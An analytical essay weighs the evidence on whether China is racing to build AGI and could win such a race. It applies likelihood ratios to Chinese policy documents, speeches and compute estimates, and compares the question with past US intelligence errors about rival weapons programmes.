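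Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the party's Central Science and Technology Commission, said in early 2025 that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". Xi's recent speeches are similar. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, he promoted AI+ and said that AI must always remain under human control (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). In November, he presented China as a testing ground for factory robots, autonomous driving and drone delivery (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). The next day, he urged Asia-Pacific leaders to "encourage the broad application of AI" (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026).

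ChinaTalk's Believer dismissed Ding's comment as diplomatic rhetoric meant to avoid alarming Washington. This is a good objection to all of these speeches, because leaders who were racing would also have good reason to talk this way in front of foreigners. The ratio for the speeches is therefore about 0.9.

The language of the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi is even weaker evidence of China's intentions. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two governments agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", hold talks on its risks and benefits, and open a channel for serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so its use at the summit is no sign that Beijing is trying to build ASI.

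The USCC relied on less evidence than any of this when it called for an AGI project in 2024. Lovely found that its report, which has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, mentions AGI only in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He also found technical mistakes, including repeated references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. He asked why the commission would have left out solid evidence of a Chinese race if it had any. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues more broadly that the evidence does not support the story of a US-China race to AGI, and that the story is itself dangerous.

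One reply is that public statements reveal little about private policy, and the commission may have seen classified material that it could not print. Lovely himself accepts that world leaders have an incentive to exaggerate how cooperative they are. But this is a stronger objection to using speeches as evidence than to using plans. A five-year plan tells thousands of officials what to spend money on, and a leadership that hid its main goal from them would find it harder to mobilise the country. A small secret programme could avoid this problem, but a national race would need a lot of electricity, chips and people.

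The reply also weakens the evidence for a race. If public documents are uninformative, so are the 2017 plan and the Politburo's 2023 statements, and the analyst is left with the probability they gave to a race before reading any of them. Someone might still give more weight to an admission of racing than to a denial, since an admission would go against China's interests, but the leadership has not made one so far.

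### The interests of those who supply the estimates

Many people who describe a race have something to gain from one. OpenAI has said that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", and any American AI company that wants more electricity or lighter regulation can use a Chinese rival as an argument. The USCC's job is to report on security risks from China. CSET ended its study of Chinese papers by recommending a national programme to monitor foreign science, which is the kind of work CSET does. People who doubt the race can have interests too. Those who want to slow AI development would have an easier case to make if China were not racing, and companies that sell chips to China would prefer less alarm.

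Chinese sources have different incentives when they talk about AGI. A founder may be trying to attract researchers and investors. Gao Wen, who heads a state-backed laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, called the technology the "strategic commanding height in great power competition" in the People's Daily in February 2025. He may believe this, but as a laboratory director he also benefits if the party believes it. City officials have reason to label a programme AGI once the Politburo has used the term. Diplomats have the opposite incentive and play down competition when they speak abroad.

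A source with an interest in the matter can still be right, but its claim is only useful evidence if the source would have been less likely to make it if the facts were different. If a lobbyist would warn of a Chinese race whether or not China intended one, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change our estimate.

Lovely reproduces a comment by the writer Gwern about Steve Hsu, whom Gwern describes as a long-time China hawk who often predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West. After meeting investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024, Hsu reported that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project and no race. He said people there expected to catch up a few years after any American breakthrough and then win on cost. This is a second-hand report of one man's trip, but it is stronger evidence because it goes against Hsu's usual views.

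### A worked update

The ratios so far fall into groups, because several pieces of evidence have a common cause.

| Evidence | Ratios taken separately | Ratio taken together |
|---|---|---|
| Official interest in general AI: 2017 plan, 2023 Politburo meeting, programmes in Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai | 1.1, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Research papers, Wuhan and founders' ambitions | – | 1.2 |
| Emphasis on applications: AI+, the five-year plan's "explore", the 2026 work report, leaders' speeches | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.4 |
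| No visible national AGI programme or pooling of chips for one | – | 0.5 |

The ratio in the bottom row comes from two guesses. If China were racing, outsiders might have a 50% chance of noticing a national programme or a large pooling of chips by now. If China were not racing, they might have a 3% chance of thinking they had seen one. The chances of seeing nothing would then be 50% and 97%, and their ratio is about 0.5.

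An official who starts at even odds multiplies them by 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.36, which gives a 26% probability that China is racing.

Suppose the official treats every sign of interest in general AI as independent. The ratio for that group rises from 1.5 to 1.1 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 3.1, and the probability rises to 43%. This calculation is wrong because local governments respond to the Politburo. Once the Politburo had told officials to attach importance to general AI, some cities would have launched programmes whether the Politburo intended a race or only wanted to encourage an industry, so each programme adds little evidence beyond the meeting itself.

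A sceptic can make the same mistake in the other direction by multiplying the four ratios for the emphasis on applications. This gives 0.16, where the group deserves 0.4, and lowers the probability to 13%. The work report and the five-year plan both came out in March 2026 and set out the same policy as AI+, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. If the official makes both mistakes, the result is 23%, close to the original 26%, but only because the errors happen to cancel.

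In the earlier example, with F at 30 and M at 70, the break-even probability was 30%. An official who counts the signs of interest separately would therefore build the project, while one who read the same documents but grouped the signs would not.

The starting point matters at least as much. With the grouped ratios, an official who starts at 20% ends at 8%, and one who starts at 80% ends at 59%. Anyone who starts above about 54% ends above the 30% line. An official who thinks Beijing is good at hiding its plans should move all the ratios towards 1. If they become 1.2, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.8, an official who starts at 50% ends at 46%.

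### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

Pooling chips would be the most informative sign. If the government took computing power from many users and gave it to one or two laboratories for very large training runs, a race would be by far the best explanation. Under the guesses above, the official is about 17 times as likely to see pooling if China is racing as if it isn't (50% against 3%), so seeing it would raise the official's probability of a race to 92%. Not seeing it would only halve the odds, leaving the probability at 26%, because a racing China might have hidden the pooling or not yet begun it.

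ChinaTalk found no such concentration in early 2025. Under the new five-year plan, the government will explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters and take more control over where data centres go, so this could change. But Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, writing in the DigiChina collection, sees the planned national computing network as a way to get more out of scarce chips by sending work to underused data centres. Such a network would help many users at once, unlike a single enormous cluster reserved for one developer.

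A national AGI programme with its own budget, deadline and senior official in charge would be almost as strong a sign. The plans and speeches described here contain no such programme. ChinaTalk noted that Xi likes to invoke "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons and a satellite, but that he had not applied the idea to AGI.

It would also suggest an intent to race if China's leading laboratories all stopped publishing their methods and releasing their models at about the same time, without an obvious commercial reason. Official policy has so far favored openness. In the 2026 work report the government promised to support open-source AI communities, and DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to use. Chorzempa points out that the plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to become more closed. If one company did so to protect its revenue, that would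 be weak evidence of an intent to race, but an official order to all of them would be strong evidence.

Limits on travel are the only sign that has partly appeared. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that these people might reveal confidential information or that the US might detain them as bargaining chips. A government would have both worries about any valuable industry, so the advice raises the probability of a race only slightly. A ban on all foreign travel, even to friendly countries, for everyone who trains the largest models would be much harder to explain if China were not racing.

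## Judging whether China could get there first

For this decision, China's capability means the chance that, if it raced, it would reach AGI before American companies or soon after them. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, but China has a small fraction of the computing power.

### Chinese models

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared it with American models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi scored 337, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so it had reached 93 days by 3 December, when Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

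Other measures put open models slightly further back. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, though Mozilla campaigns for open software and would like the gap to be small. An earlier comparison on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so the private figure is probably the better guide to general ability.

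None of these figures covers closed Chinese models. According to Bloomberg, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights and said the model rivals the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company's launch claim is weak evidence, but the best Chinese model may be closer to the frontier than Kimi is.

### Chips and computing power

The gap in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much power the buildings could handle by counting the cooling units, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimate that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a common unit. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in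 Tennessee. The estimate could be off by a factor of two, but even the top of their range, 141,000, would be only 12%. They found two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

| | Computing power in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site, late 2026 | 81,000 |
| The same site, projected for early 2028 | 141,000 |
| All Huawei Ascend 910C chips sold by March 2026 | about 690,000 |
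| Huawei's total output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Foreign cloud capacity available to China in 2026 | about 1 million |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | about 1.1 million |
| Nvidia's total output in 2026 | 23 million |

The third row bears on the pooling of chips, which would be the clearest sign of a race. If Beijing had seized every 910C that Huawei had sold by March and put them all in one place, it would have had about 60% of the capacity of a single American site. (China also has Nvidia chips and other domestic ones, and nobody outside knows exactly how many.)

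Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that it will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China could make that year would raise the share to only 11%.

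Chinese developers are nevertheless moving to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for one of its models, the news site TechNode reported. But answering users' questions is easier on weak chips than training a leading model. When DeepSeek earlier tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of the 950DT version at a new site in Inner Mongolia (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). That would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, and would give DeepSeek about as much computing power as Horinger has now. Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand for these chips, so it has shelved its plans to sell them abroad (Shilov 2026, *Huawei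 shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

China has plenty of electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a huge programme of power construction that could help China narrow the gap. A country with plentiful power can run less efficient chips, but it still has to obtain them.

### How far Washington controls the supply

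China's capability depends partly on American decisions. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That would be more than three times Huawei's output for 2026. But sales on that scale would require willing buyers, and Hart reports that Chinese companies have avoided American chips even where licences exist.

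Renting chips abroad has been more important. In October the Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put the foreign cloud capacity available to China at about a million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is slightly more than everything Huawei will make in 2026.

The US Commerce Department moved to close this route on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if the centre provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news article, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, less than 1% of Horinger. The rule also requires licences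 for most shipments of such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries from which they might reach China.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains its models on rented chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the company who expect the time between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it loses all foreign computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. These are forecasts made within days of the rule, and Moonshot is already looking for capacity in Europe. Its rival Z.ai has begun using its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

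### Why released models are a poor measure

Laboratories do not release their best models as soon as they have them. Raschka's figures use the dates on which models became public, but who would win a race depends on when each laboratory had them. The two are related by a simple formula:

true lag = lag between releases + time the American model was held back − time the Chinese model was held back

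If Anthropic had kept its model for four months before release and Moonshot had kept Kimi for one, the true lag would be about 154 days, rather than the 64 days between their releases. These holding times are invented, and an outsider cannot easily check the real ones. If Chinese laboratories hold their models longer than American ones do, the gap between releases overstates China's lag.

A short lag can also come from copying. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Anthropic has since linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot.

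Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, quotes an American official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Recent delays give the official's view some support. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, which one person attributed partly to American companies making their models harder to distil. Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) reports that Moonshot has responded by distilling models from those two companies instead.

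A laboratory that relies on distillation needs someone ahead of it to copy. The method can keep China close behind the leader, but it is much less useful for taking the lead. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

Stealing a model's weights would be quicker, because the thief would have the whole model at once. This was Aschenbrenner's worry about start-ups. A theft on the day an American company reached AGI could reduce China's lag to nothing, whatever the public indexes had shown the week before. China would still need chips to run its copy. If it had less computing power than the US, it could run fewer copies and would have more trouble building the next model.

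A lag of a few months matters most if AI takes over much of AI research. Suppose the leading models make research three times as fast, and China reaches the same level four months later. By then the American companies will have made as much progress as they once made in a year, so a four-month lag will mean three times as large a difference in ability as it once would have. If China's AI researchers also have fewer chips for their experiments, the lag in months will grow too.

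American companies could also lose some of their lead by slowing down, as they pledged to do in September. Each month of a pause that Chinese laboratories do not match would shorten the lead by about a month, so a lead of three to nine months would be gone after a pause of about the same length.

### What China could hide

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. These machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Former ASML engineers had helped copy the technology, and the prototype was finished in early 2025. It could generate the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

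So China kept a major technical advance out of public view for most of a year. An analyst who assumed China was nowhere near such a machine would have been wrong. But the discovery of the prototype changes estimates for the 2030s more than for the next two years, because a factory needs many reliable machines. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese machines of this kind to matter until after 2030.

Computing power on the scale of Colossus 2 would be harder to hide than a breakthrough in chipmaking or a better training method, because a million chips need large sites, cooling towers and power lines that satellites can see. Scattered chips would be easier to hide. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using its computing power without something like a requirement for cloud companies to identify their customers.

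### How long a late start would take

Even if China is not racing to build AGI now, it could decide to race later. How soon that decision would affect its models depends mostly on whether it already had the chips.

Suppose China had plenty of AI chips, spread across many data centres. Officials might need three months to choose a laboratory and give it authority. Installing the chips at one site might take another four months, the time Epoch AI assumes between a Huawei chip's sale and its use. A first large model might take six more, the usual interval between Moonshot's major releases. The total would be 13 months, or somewhat less if the steps overlap. Even with a late start, China could build on the experienced researchers and good models its laboratories already have.

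A Chinese project would take longer with today's chip supply. Even if Huawei gave the project every chip it made at the 2026 rate, matching Colossus 2 as it stands now would take 15 months of production. Installation would take another four months and training six, for a total of about two years, and the American sites would have grown in the meantime. Taking chips from existing users would be faster, but it would deprive the factories and online services that China's AI policy is meant to support. Building more memory plants would be slower. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expected to take about three years to increase its wafers for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month to 100,000.

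If China starts pursuing AGI late, that effort matters little if AGI is a year away, and much more if it is five years away. It would matter sooner if China acquired millions of H200s for ordinary commercial use, because it would already have the chips when it decided to pursue AGI.

### Combining intent and capability

China's chance of winning depends heavily on when AGI arrives. The figures below are rough judgements that assume China starts racing now, and "close behind" means within six months.

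| If AGI arrives | China is first | China is close behind |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 5% | 30% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 15% | 35% |
| After 2032 | 35% | 35% |

The probability in the first row is low because China would have to win with a small fraction of the chips, through a better method, theft or a long American pause. China is much more likely to finish close behind, since its models are close behind now. By the period in the last row, China may have its own lithography machines and far more memory, and its advantage in electricity would matter more.

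An official who assigns the three periods probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% gets a 14% chance that China, if it is racing, would be first, and a 33% chance that it would be close behind. Multiplying the 14% by the earlier 26% estimate that China is racing gives a probability of just under 4% that China is racing and will win.

The same figures affect the break-even probability. This example again sets F at 30 and assumes that not building causes a loss of 100 if a racing China gets to AGI first. If only an outright win counts, M is 14 and the break-even probability is 68%. If a close second is just as bad for the United States, M is 47 and the break-even probability is 39%. Deciding how much a close second matters can therefore change the answer more than a better count of Chinese chips would. Both thresholds are above 26%, so an official with these estimates would not build.

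China's capability also matters if it is not racing, because it might start later. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it starts later and a 10% chance that it would then win. An American project that prevented such a win would avoid an expected loss of 2, so the net loss from a false alarm, F, would fall from 30 to 28. If China had ample chips and its chance of winning from a late start were 40%, F would fall to 22. So if China is not racing, the case for building is stronger when it has ample chips than when it has few, though still much weaker than if it had ample chips and were already racing.

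### Likely errors in each direction

For the next two or three years, overestimating China's capability is probably the more common mistake. New models get more attention than memory shortages, and a good score on a public test looks the same whether a laboratory got it through original research or distillation. Targets can also mislead. According to Hart, China's industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops of AI computing power by 2030. If the ministry counts in the usual way, that equals about 10 million H100s, less than half of what Nvidia will make in 2026 alone. Some Chinese technology leaders are more cautious than their admirers abroad. In January, they played down hopes of overtaking the United States (eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026)), though they may also have wanted more government help.

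An analyst who looks only at chips could make the opposite mistake and underestimate China. Huawei's output doesn't include the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in, and a count of H100-equivalents leaves out improvements in software. Z.ai says that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times its size. If that is right, developers can do more with a given number of chips than they used to. But American laboratories can adopt the same improvements, especially when Chinese developers publish them.

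Forecasts for the 2030s are more likely to underestimate China, because they tend to assume that today's shortages will continue. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028, but it assumes that China will not have its own advanced lithography machines by then. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 if it masters those machines while American data centres run short of power. That possibility matters much more to an official who expects AGI in 2035 than to one who expects it in 2027.

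## How often past judgements of rival weapons programmes were wrong

The estimates in the last two sections are judgements about a secretive rival. American officials have been making such judgements since 1939, and some of the best-known were badly wrong. Officials feared a German atomic bomb and a Soviet missile force, neither of which existed, and they expected the first Soviet atomic test years later than it happened.

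### The German atomic bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter that the physicist Leo Szilárd had helped draft, warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Roosevelt approved uranium research that October. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he believed the United States could not risk letting Hitler be the only one with such a weapon.

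Roosevelt had no formal estimate of how likely a German bomb was, and the United States had little reliable intelligence about it until late in the war. But the leaders of the Manhattan Project were convinced for most of the war that they were in a race with Germany, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*.

There was hardly a race for the atomic bomb, because Germany considered a full effort and decided against it in June 1942, when the US Army was only just setting up the Manhattan Project (Belfield 2022, *Are you really in a race?*). The German physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the raw materials and workers were needed for other weapons. The Americans found out in November 1944, when Samuel Goudsmit, who led a mission to investigate German nuclear work,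 concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon (quoted in National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Race for the Bomb*).

At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP in a year. Belfield thinks it did more harm by bringing nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since a peacetime government would have struggled to justify the expense and the Soviet Union caught up quickly only by spying on the American work. This is conjecture, since another government might have built the bomb in the late 1940s anyway. Historians also still argue about whether the bombs shortened the war with Japan.

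Building the bomb may still have been reasonable given what people knew in 1941 and 1942. If a Hitler with sole possession of the bomb would have been 19 times as bad as an unnecessary American project, building was justified so long as the chance of a German programme was above 5%. Germany had discovered fission and still had some of the world's best physicists, so an official with no good intelligence could hardly have put the chance lower than that. The scientists' mistake about Germany does not by itself make their decision a bad one, and Belfield accepts that they were arguably right to start.

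The decision to continue is harder to defend on the same grounds. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, asked to leave once it was clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. By Ellsberg's account, he was the only scientist to resign for this reason. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalled that colleagues with similar doubts most often stayed because they wanted to know whether the theory worked. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, had already said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

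By then the original comparison no longer applied. The probability of a German bomb had fallen almost to zero, but the government had already spent much of the money and found new uses for the weapon. One could defend finishing it for use against Japan, but that was a new decision and needed its own argument, and few of those who had joined because of Hitler seem to have treated it as one. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) wants the leaders of any American AGI project to keep the option of abandoning it if they can't build AGI safely. They would need the same option if China turned out not to be racing.

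### The bomber and missile gaps

Between 1955 and 1957, American intelligence agencies jointly projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA, it never had more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers. Photographs from U-2 spy planes helped CIA analysts correct the error by 1958. By Belfield's account, the United States had meanwhile expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500 bombers, though it would surely have bought many of them anyway.

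The agencies then made a larger error about missiles. Until early 1957 they expected the first Soviet intercontinental missiles to be ready in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the Sputnik satellite, their estimates jumped.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
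| June 1961 | up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |

The agencies were not equally confident. In December 1960 Air Force intelligence expected up to 1,200 missiles by mid-1965, while the Army and Navy consistently gave figures well below the CIA's and closer to the truth. They also read the same evidence differently. When Soviet missile tests stopped for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the Air Force concluded that the missile worked and that deployment was under way. The CIA, Army and Navy suspected unsolved technical problems, and they were right. Satellite photographs settled the matter during 1961. (Belfield dates the correction to June of that year, but Garthoff shows that the large reduction came in September.)

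Ellsberg had worked on the problem at RAND, and the news shook his view of Soviet aims as well as Soviet missile numbers. The years from 1959 to 1962 had been Moscow's only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States, and it had not tried. Belfield estimates that the false alarm brought large missile forces forward by about five years. He adds that the way Washington revealed what it knew, in a speech during a Soviet party congress, may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Both effects are hard to establish, but it is clearer that the American build-up did not slow when its original justification disappeared.

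Garthoff says the estimates were high partly because analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case. They thought an underestimate could bring disaster, whereas an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. In the terms used here, they believed M was much larger than F. That may have been true, but it justifies a low break-even probability, not a high estimate. If analysts raise their estimate of p because a missed race would be terrible, and the president then applies a low threshold for the same reason, the government counts the danger twice.

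After 1961 the agencies made the opposite mistake. They assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and the forecasts in the last three rows of the table were all too low. The Soviet build-up then helped cause a second missile scare in the 1970s.

### The first Soviet atomic test

In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor estimated that the Soviet Union would probably be able to produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. The analysts called such long-range forecasts educated guesswork, but by July 1948 they were giving mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated that judgement on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that more analysis had made the forecast more precise but less accurate.

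The analysts assumed a slow programme because Western geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore. Better evidence was available from late 1946, when a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. That was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the supposed Soviet reserves could support, but the analysts trusted the reserve estimate. Even the worst case they considered in June 1947 put the first bomb no earlier than January 1950.

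Groves was further off. He expected the Soviets to need 20 years, partly because American industrialists had told him that Soviet factories could not do the work. The president of DuPont, which had built the American plutonium plant, was much closer. At a meeting in June 1945, described by the historian Vince Houghton in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, the DuPont president estimated that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a similar plant if they had the basic plans. Soviet spies had obtained a great deal of American bomb research, and the Soviets tested their first bomb four years after the meeting.

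President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, notes that just three days earlier CIA analysts had again given mid-1953 as the most probable date. The mistake contributed to the CIA's decision to close the office responsible the following year. Its effect on policy is harder to measure. Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in January 1950. An accurate forecast would have given his government longer to consider that choice, but the Soviet bomb would have put pressure on him whenever it came.

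The CIA then overcorrected. In an internal memorandum in August 1950, it wrote that the Soviet Union had 25 bombs and could use them against the United States. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons that year.

### Soviet biological weapons and Iraq

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. American officials suspected cheating, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and in the 1980s they publicly accused Moscow of it. But they had no firm idea of the programme's scale until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Tens of thousands of people had worked on it, many in laboratories with a civilian cover. No one used the weapons in a war, so the mistake did little harm, but for years Western governments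 were poorly prepared for a serious threat.

Soviet leaders also misjudged the Americans. Belfield says that they cheated at least partly because they assumed the Americans would, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969 and had its weapons destroyed. The American promise not to compete was public and true, but it did not convince Soviet leaders. Washington then largely missed the scale of the Soviet programme.

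American agencies at first underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme and later overestimated it. In 1990 they knew that Saddam Hussein wanted a nuclear weapon, but they usually estimated that he would need five to ten years to get one. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a large secret effort to enrich uranium, partly by electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had largely abandoned after 1945. American planners had not known about many of the sites and so had not bombed them. Iraq may have been only one to three years from a bomb. The error did less harm than it might have because Iraq's invasion of Kuwait led to a war and then to inspections.

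In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes, and in some areas expanding them. They had only moderate confidence that it would have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009, and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003, and the estimate was the main public reason, though not the only one. The following year, the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that it had found no significant stocks of banned weapons. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

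The two mistakes were connected, because analysts who had missed one hidden programme tended to treat a lack of evidence in 2002 as a sign of good concealment. Analysts also overcorrected after the Soviet test in 1949 and, in the other direction, after the missile gap. Those who remember the last failure most vividly may therefore be more likely to make the opposite mistake.

### Error rates

These cases are famous because the agencies got them wrong, so they can't show how often such estimates fail. When a reader of his essay raised this objection, Belfield replied that he meant the essay as a cautionary tale and had not tried to measure which error was more common. Secrecy also distorts the sample, because a correct estimate may stay classified for decades and no one can count a secret programme that was never discovered.

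Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority in 2018, compared Cold War estimates of nuclear programmes with what historians now know. British and American estimates were right well over 90% of the time, though many of the judgements were probably easy because most countries never tried to build a bomb. When analysts were wrong, they usually underestimated a programme's progress, and since the 1960s they had underestimated it ten times as often as they had exaggerated it. Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for large, complex programmes and those that relied on imports, and more accurate where there were international inspectors. China's AI effort is large and complex, depends heavily on foreign chips and has no inspectors.

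Most of the famous errors began as errors about capability, which new evidence could correct. Analysts can count missile sites in satellite images, for example. Intentions are harder to observe, and they can change. Garthoff notes that the CIA could watch Soviet forces gather around Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979 but could not say whether Moscow would use them. Forecasts of capability also depended on judgements about intentions. To forecast how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in five years, analysts had to assume how many it wanted, and they assumed too many in 1957 and too few in 1964.

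*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021) provides the best evidence on judgements of intent. It checks nearly 200 assessments, made by American agencies between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries would seek nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of the testable ones were right, but accuracy improved sharply over the period. Only six of the 14 forecasts that the agencies made with certainty in 1957 and 1958 came true, compared with 29 of 31 from 1960 to 1966.

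His *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* contains enough detail to work out the likelihood ratio of a warning, the measure used earlier for evidence about China:

| | Warned, when the country did seek weapons | Warned, when it did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 14 of 18 (78%) | 18 of 25 (72%) | 1.1 |
| 1960–66 | 43 of 56 (77%) | 8 of 100 (8%) | 9.6 |

In the late 1950s, then, a warning was almost worthless, but a few years later it was strong evidence.

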